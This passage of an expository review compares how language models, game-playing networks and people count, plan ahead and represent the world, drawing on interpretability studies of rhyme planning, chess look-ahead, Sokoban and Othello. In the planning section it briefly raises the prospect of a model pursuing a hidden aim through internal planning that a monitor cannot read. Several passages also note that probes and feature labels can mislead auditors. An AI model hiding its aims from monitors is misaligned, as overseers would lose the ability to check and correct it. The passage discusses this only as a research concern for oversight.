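The match also depends on how finely the researcher divides the steps. In broad steps, Llama and the bilingual who described adding 7 to 11 use the same algorithm. They turn the month into a number, add, and turn the result back into a month. But Llama does the addition on several circles at once, and nothing in the research on human arithmetic suggests that people do this.

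The model may add rather than recite the months because of its design. Reciting six months takes six steps in a row, and a transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers. Adding takes the same number of layers for long and short intervals, and the model already has neurons that add. Its training text may also play a part, since it contains many dates with August written as 8. This explanation is speculative, because nobody has compared the methods of similar models trained with and without such dates.

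Backward questions would be a further test. If Llama subtracts, "four months before July" should be easy, and "four months before February" should be hard because the answer falls in the previous year. A model that recites the list should do worse on both than on the matching forward questions. Results for seven-month intervals in both directions would also allow a more direct comparison with people than existing results do, since Feucht and colleagues used intervals of up to 24 months.

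### Counting the characters in a line

Models also count without being asked. Some documents, such as old emails and computer files, limit each line to a maximum number of characters. To predict where the next line break will come, a model has to track the current line's length in characters, even though it receives text as tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

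The model adds up the lengths of the tokens. For example, if "The", " parcel" and " was" are separate tokens, their lengths are 3, 7 and 4, and the count is 14. The count corresponds to a position on a curved manifold, here a bent path through the space of possible activations. As the line gets longer, the activations move along the path. Attention then twists the path so the model can estimate how much room is left on the line.

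Each sparse feature is active over a limited range of counts, so together the features divide the path into sections. Gurnee and colleagues call this arrangement "analogous to biological place cells", neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In both cases, a group of units with overlapping ranges can represent a position more precisely than any single unit can. The overlap also helps to explain the bend. Counts of 10 and 12 activate many of the same features, but a count of 60 activates different ones, so the path keeps turning in new directions.

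The comparison covers only how the two systems represent position, not how they compute it. An animal works out where it is from what it senses and how it moves, whereas the model adds up token lengths. A person can tell whether a word will fit on a line by looking at the remaining space. The study therefore gives no reason to think that people count characters as Claude does, or that they use place cells to do it.

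A follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found features whose activity peaks at a certain position. But automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting, so an auditor searching the labels for a counting mechanism could overlook one the model was using.

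## How models and people plan ahead

Planning means choosing between many possible sequences of steps by working out where each would lead, whereas adding 36 and 59 takes a few steps that lead to one answer. In chess, if each player has 30 possible moves per turn, there are 900 possible sequences after each side moves once and 810,000 after each moves twice. Nobody can examine them all, so a comparison between people and networks has to cover how far ahead they look, which alternatives they examine and in what order, and what happens when a plan fails.

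### How people search for a move

Psychologists have found it hard to predict individual chess players' moves, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers wrote a program to choose moves the way they thought people might, and fitted it to each player separately.

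The program gives any position a quick score by counting patterns of pieces:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where each c is the number of times a pattern appears on the board and each w is the weight of that pattern. It then builds a tree of possible continuations. In the paper's example, black's most promising move scores 2.3. The program looks at three replies by white, finds that one of them lowers the score to 0.3, and gives black's move that lower score because white would choose that reply. It then compares black's options again to decide which to explore next. This procedure, best-first search, spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. The program also removes low-scoring moves from the tree, a shortcut that programmers call pruning, and it sometimes overlooks a pattern, as an inattentive player might.

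In games between 40 people, the program predicted 41 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to. Its searches also predicted how long people took (with an average correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but they are evidence about how people chose their moves as well as which moves they chose. The researchers compared 22 alternative programs and concluded that the pattern scores, the tree search and the lapses of attention were all necessary.

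Planning depth here is the number of moves, counting both players', in the best line the program had found. The program matched people best at a depth of four to six, which is more than people say they plan and more than earlier studies found. The later moves in such a line are only loosely planned, and the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths. The evidence that depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for the exact depth. Over five sessions, 30 people planned more deeply and overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, with an estimated 36 points due to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also grew with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

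Expertise depends on recognising patterns as well as searching ahead, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe a long debate over which contributes more. According to chunking theory, which *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* summarises, chess experts remember typical groups of three or four pieces together with the moves that usually suit them. When they recognise a group, they can think of a move before they start searching. In a memory test, better four-in-a-row players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses for its scores, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that quicker recognition also lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people facing an unfamiliar game use simpler scores and search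 much less deeply than this expert model.

People also stop exploring some sequences just because they contain something unpleasant. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people move between six boxes by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and people planned sequences of two to eight moves. For one group, at least one of the best sequences always avoided the largest losses. For the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. All three groups tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, even when this lowered their total.

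To test this explanation, the researchers compared several mathematical models of people's choices. Suppose someone stops looking further with probability g after an ordinary move and with probability s after a large loss. The chance that they ever consider a gain that lies beyond two ordinary moves and one large loss is

(1 − g)² × (1 − s)

A model with separate values for g and s fitted people's choices better than a model with a single value for both. When it also included people's attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, it predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 77 per cent for a model that evaluates every sequence to the end. People accepted a large loss in a three-move problem but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

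### What counts as planning a word

People also plan ahead when they speak. An English speaker who correctly says "an accountant" must have settled on the next word, or at least its first sound, before saying "an". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research on how people plan their words. Some of that research describes planning in conversation as incremental, meaning that speakers work out a message in stages. This makes it harder to say how far ahead people typically plan in speech than in a board game.

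A language model's activations can contain information about words it has not yet produced. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for calling this planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead to the planned one. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. It is probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

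Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. The model may also not use the information the probe finds. To show planning, researchers have to change the representation and see whether both the later word and the words before it change.

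Planning in a board game involves more than this definition requires. A model could meet both conditions by choosing the first rhyme that fits, without comparing it with any other. Evidence that a model plans a word therefore doesn't show that it searches through alternatives the way people do in four-in-a-row.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

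When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". The planned word therefore influenced both the ending and the words leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. In a further test, changing the planned word had an effect only when the change was made at the line break.

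Lindsey and colleagues then took 25 poems at random and injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model with the "green" features injected wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green". The line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the injected plan overrode the rhyme scheme.

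However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the best continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

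In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the model chose "an" less often. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had made a mistake, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The same changes made almost no difference when the right article was "a", which is the more common choice. To check whether "accountant" was simply associated with "an", the researchers froze the model's other features. The effect became much weaker, so the planned word works largely through intermediate features that select the article.

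A smaller model may work out which word it needs later in a sentence but fail to choose earlier words that fit it. When asked how many dogs remain after four of five have left, some of the Qwen-3 models could calculate the answer but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming requires a longer plan, and the Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers replaced that sound with another at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words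 it wrote before the rhyme did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The researchers found only occasional short plans, such as when a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's line. But features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and the researchers found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Claude and Gemma can thus rhyme by different procedures, and one can't tell from the couplet alone which procedure a model used.

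Gemma-2-2B planned ahead in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model improvised elsewhere in the same set of tasks, so whether a model plans can vary from one token to the next.

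### Where the rhyme is held

Maar and colleagues credited models with planning more readily than Hanna and Ameisen did. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and reported planning in all of them. To change a rhyme, they averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to its activations at the end of a new first line. When they steered Gemma2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight", the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

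To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line leads towards the rhyme, the model should often recover the word without seeing the one it rhymes with. Every model did so more often than chance. Steering a model towards the noun in its answer also changed its choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

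The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues' test could give a result above chance even if the model planned only the few words just before the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention components that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these mostly affected word choice towards the end of that line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that the plans are short.

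The effect of steering may also have a simpler explanation. In most of the models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may simply make the model treat the line as if it ended in a different sound. A model that attends to that word whenever it needs a rhyme doesn't have to plan the rhyme in advance.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In the largest models of three families, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at later tokens. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases, and five attention components accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B,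 it had almost no effect, because these models kept using the last word of the first line. The probe could read the rhyme at the line break in all three models, so an auditor with no other test would have missed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there.

Planning seems to increase with size, but size alone doesn't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is the largest of these models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan because it always supplies the correct previous words, so a model that chooses the wrong article doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. Models that learn from their own complete answers, as in reinforcement learning, do have to continue from their earlier choices and may plan more. This matters for oversight because a model that plans internally could pursue a hidden aim without writing anything about it that a monitor could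 read. The best current models are far more capable than any in these experiments, so Qwen-3's short plans are a poor guide to how far ahead the best models plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the best sequence of moves in advance. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search procedure that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without that procedure. The network chooses a move after one pass through 15 layers. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could alter what it represents about a single square.

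The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, to make it less likely that simple pattern recognition was enough to solve them. In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, black has to capture it with a pawn, and white gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who considers only the knight move has no reason to care about h4, but that square should affect the network's choice of the knight move if the network looks ahead.

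The researchers made a small change to each board that affected which move was best, then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the original. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the network gives that move. In layer 10, copying the activations for the destination of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

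They also found an attention component in layer 12 that often copies information from the destination of the follow-up move to the destination of the first move. Blocking this connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy. Together, these results are good evidence that a later move influences the network's current choice. But they concern a single line of play and don't show that the network compares it with others.

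Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. The network used information about moves up to the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move, although the evidence became weaker with distance and varied with the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it represented both.

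The network may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network favoured at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network favoured the winning move at an intermediate layer but a different move at the final layer. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and the moves in the winning line still affected the output.

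The later layers had shifted towards safer play. In 87 per cent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles. An auditor who found the winning line in a middle layer and expected the network to play it would have been wrong on every one of these puzzles.

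The people in Huys and colleagues' experiment also avoided good sequences that went through a loss, apparently because they stopped evaluating a sequence at the loss and so never considered the gain after it. The chess network, by contrast, represents what follows the sacrifice, but its later layers reject the move anyway. This difference isn't visible from the chosen moves alone.

### Plans in Sokoban

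In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a maze until each is on a goal square. Some pushes can't be undone, so a careless one can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied recurrent networks that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a description of the rules. A recurrent network carries a memory from one round of computation to the next, so it can keep working on a plan.

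*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to draw one network's plan on the board as it developed. In some levels, the network formed a naive plan, then changed it when it proved impossible or could be improved. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and affected what it did. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more rounds of computation before it had to push anything. The researchers showed that training rewards this habit.

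In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how such a plan forms. The network has separate sets of activations for different directions. A high value at a square means the network will push a box in that direction when the box gets there. Its weights extend these values from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a route fails, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. This is a form of backtracking, a standard search technique in which a program returns to an earlier point and tries something else.

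### How the plans compare

| | People | Language models | Chess network | Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Four to six moves in the best-fitting model of four-in-a-row, and more with practice | Often a few words, but a whole line in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Up to seven moves, with weak evidence for the last | About 50 steps |
| Alternatives | Several, but people drop weak or unpleasant ones | "Rabbit" and "habit" active together in Claude | Two lines of play in some puzzles | New routes replace failed ones |
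| Order | Most promising move first | In Claude, the rhyme before the rest of the line | Information passes from later moves to earlier ones | Forwards from boxes and backwards from goals |
| Revision | Scores change as people consider replies | Not tested in these experiments | Later layers can override a solution | The network erases the end of a failed route |

The depths are not on one scale, so they don't show that the chess network plans further ahead than people do. A Sokoban step may be one square along an empty corridor with no opponent, whereas a four-in-a-row player has to allow for many replies to each move. The depths were also measured differently. The human figure is the depth at which a program best imitates people's choices, while the network figures come from activations, where a probe may find only faint traces of a seventh move.

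Best-first search explores one branch at a time, while the chess network can process several lines in parallel because every layer works on all the squares at once. However, a model can represent two options without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a network of links, where every problem had two correct paths and a false one. Before a model wrote its answer, its activations contained six to eight times as much information about the correct path it didn't use as about the false one. With longer paths, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.8. The models kept track of alternatives, but the measurements are correlations and don't show that the models compared the paths before choosing.

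In this evidence, the Sokoban network comes closest to human planning when it revises a plan. Like a person who discovers a problem, it gives up part of the plan and tries another. The extra circuits it walks at the start also resemble human behaviour. In one of van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments, people planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds for a move than when they had five. The chess network can't take longer over a hard position because it has a fixed number of layers. Design therefore seems to affect how human-like a network's planning can be, as it does in modular addition.

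None of these experiments gave people and a network the same planning problem and examined how both solved it. The closest is *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, which trained networks on people's four-in-a-row moves to estimate how well any model could predict those moves. Those networks learned to imitate human choices, so they can't show whether a network that learns only to win would come to plan the way people do.

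Researchers could train such a network and compare its most influential squares with the ones people look at. They could also check whether it looks further ahead as its play improves, as people do. The puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, in which people plan a route to between one and eight targets, would allow a similar comparison without an opponent. Huys and colleagues' task would test pruning directly. If a network prunes as people seem to, its activations should contain little information about a gain that lies behind a large loss. If it behaves like the chess network instead, the gain should be easy to find in the middle layers, even when the network avoids the loss.

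## How models and people represent the world they act in

A system that plans a move or a route has to represent its surroundings and how its actions would change them. Researchers call this representation a world model. Psychologists have studied world models in animals and people for decades. Several groups have also looked for them in neural networks that learned only from lists of moves, turns or positions.

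### Maps in brains

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat learning a maze forms a "cognitive map" of it instead of memorising a chain of turns. Blocking the usual route tests this, because the memorised turns become useless but a rat with a map can pick another path towards the food. Many of Tolman's rats picked such a path.

Neuroscientists later found cells that could form part of such a map. Place cells, to which researchers compared Claude's features for line length, fire when an animal is in particular places. Grid cells, in a nearby brain region, fire at many places that form a regular triangular grid across the floor. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews twenty years of research and concludes that grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.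 In one experiment the review cites, researchers disrupted mice's grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own spacing. Suppose an animal walks along a corridor, and one module has 7 cells and repeats every 7 steps, while another has 13 cells and repeats every 13. Together, these 20 cells can distinguish 91 positions, whereas a code with one place cell per position would need 91 cells. The code is also simple to update, because each step forward moves the activity in each module to the next cell in its cycle, wherever the animal is. Language models' sine-wave code for numbers combines several periods in the same way.

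These maps aren't perfect. Grid patterns bend along the walls of a trapezoidal room, tighten near boundaries and shift towards rewards. Dorrell and Whittington note that the underlying grid may still be regular, because an animal that corrects its position at a wall would produce the same recordings. People make systematic errors too. In the 1970s, the psychologists Stevens and Coupe found that people tended to place San Diego west of Reno, when it is actually east. They presumably did so because California is mostly west of Nevada. A network can therefore have errors in its world model and still resemble people.

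### A board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the model was not given the rules or the layout of the board. Because it learned to make legal moves rather than to win, it didn't need to look ahead as the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied did.

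After training, Othello-GPT's most likely move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, little better than a linear probe did on an untrained network. A more powerful probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a complicated form.

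To test whether the network uses this board to predict legal moves, the researchers edited its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. If the network does use the board, its predictions should then match the legal moves in the altered position. Measured against those moves, the original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the edit had 0.12. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have seen in training.

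The complicated form resulted from how the researchers had described the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes that used black and white instead.

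Someone watching a game would naturally describe the discs by colour. But to recover the colour from the network's code, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is:

colour = owner × turn

where owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", turn is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and the result is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can't multiply, so it fails even if the activations contain both pieces of information. The network's own code is convenient because a single rule, to trap "yours" between "mine", covers both players.

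The better description also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, leaving an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe can therefore mean that researchers looked for the wrong property, not that the network lacks a representation.

Other networks learn similar representations of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven converged on very similar features for representing the board's layout.

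### How Othello-GPT works out the board

A person following a written list of Othello moves would set up a board and update it after each move, making up to 60 updates one after another. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, where the early layers processing the next move can't access it.

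*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network instead uses many local rules that are usually but not always right. For example, if a player has played A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 is really the player's own, and later layers then have to correct it. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because the corners are rarely legal early in the game.

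The network also has neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the middle layers detected three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Each of these neurons is tied to one square, so the network has separate neurons for the same pattern in different places, whereas a person learns the rule once and applies it anywhere on the board.

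The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the local rules. One reader of their report objected that any algorithm looks like many unrelated local checks when a machine runs all its steps at once. Llama's neurons for addition had also looked like separate rules at first. But even if someone finds a compact description of Othello-GPT's rules, the network doesn't update a board move by move as people do.

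The network also does not always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to have several ways to predict legal moves, at least one of which uses its internal board.

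### Places and dates in language models

Language models trained only on text also represent the real world. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. With a suitable projection, the activations for place names form a recognisable map of the world. The result was influential, but the models it studied are now several generations old.

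Such a map may come largely from patterns in the text, as the periodic spikes in models' number codes can. Gurnee and Tegmark cite an earlier study which found that language encodes geographical information, and another which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Finding a map in a language model with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the model could use the map to work out a route.

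### A street map that could not exist

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether transformers that give good directions have a coherent map. They argue that counting how often a model's next move is legal is a weak test. In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board.

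The researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using data that covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. Some models learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, some from routes that were nearly the shortest, and some from random wandering. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

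The researchers added two tests of the map itself. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The second uses routes that reach different places or have different destinations, and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are possible after one but not the other. All the scores below run from 0 to 1.

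| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current location | Same situation, same continuations | Recognises continuations that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nearly shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models did well on the first two tests, including the probe. Only the model trained on random routes did well on the last test, and even that model often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

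The researchers then reconstructed a map from each model's routes, adding a false street only when they could not explain a route without one. Even the random-route model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed above other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain these features, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own mistakes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

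Detours revealed the difference, as they had with Tolman's rats. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with another legal one, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, the share fell to 8 per cent. The random-route model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half of its turns replaced.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests and handled unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games did neither. Efficient routes and expert games probably leave out many situations that would show a model how the rest of the world is structured. A model that learns from skilled behaviour may therefore perform well without learning that structure completely.

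These tests compare models with the true map, and the experiments did not give taxi drivers the same tests. People can also hold mental maps that could not exist, such as one that places San Diego west of Reno. The models' collapse after a single unexpected turn would look least human, because people who know a city can usually find another way.

### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict the world accurately without representing what causes it to change. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force,

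F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also answers questions about other kinds of motion.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions.

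Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time with a comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions. The transformer had apparently learned rules that worked for predicting orbits but gave it no consistent basis for predicting forces.

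This method assumes that how a model generalises from a few examples reveals which features it relies on. Vafa and colleagues applied it to Othello by assigning a random 0 or 1 to each board and training models on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. Transformers trained on Othello did so about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than untrained ones. They also tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the correct set of legal moves.

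This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' edits, which show that Othello-GPT uses a board for the task it learned. The later test examines whether a model reuses the board to learn something new. Further training also changes a network, so it may learn a shortcut even though a usable board was available. Both results matter for oversight because developers often adapt a model to tasks that its original training didn't include.

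In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals are close in space. A linear probe of the trained network explained only 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

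Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network now predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

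next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so the last two positions are enough, provided that the network can work out the acceleration. With a long record of the orbit, it can simply continue the curve.

Both methods have a human counterpart, and the length of the record determined which one the network learned. Design similarly influenced the algorithms for modular addition. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they restricted the network's attention, and the restriction reflects a property of that law, so it is hard to say how much of the physics the network discovered and how much came from its designers. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which restriction to choose.

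### Grid cells in trained networks

Researchers who study grid cells have disagreed over the same question. Several groups trained recurrent networks to track their position from their own speed and direction, a task called path integration, and found units that fired at locations that formed a grid. They proposed that path integration naturally produces grid cells. If they were right, networks and brains would have converged on a very unusual code simply because they faced the same task.

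Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs, and most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit above the researchers' threshold to count.

The output that designers trained the networks to produce mattered most. Many of the networks had to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells, each with a peak at one location. Grids appeared reliably only when a ring of inhibition surrounded each peak in a particular way, and real place cells have no such ring. Subtracting a broad peak from a narrow one creates the ring and leaves a pattern dominated by one wavelength, so the network tends to develop units whose activity repeats at that distance.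 The width of the peaks therefore set the spacing of the grid. The networks also developed only one module, whereas animals have several.

Defenders of the original claim replied that theory explains when grids should appear. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that hexagonal grids arise in networks that track their position if the networks' units, like real neurons, can't have negative activity. They also report that trained networks fit brain recordings better than hand-designed models do. In a separate response, they released a program that produced square grids without the inhibitory ring.

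Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that the grids also depended on other choices, such as randomly silencing half of certain units during training. When they reduced the silencing, the grids disappeared but the network could still track its position. They also note that artificial place cells with the ring can produce grids in networks that receive no information about movement, so path integration can't be causing the grids there.

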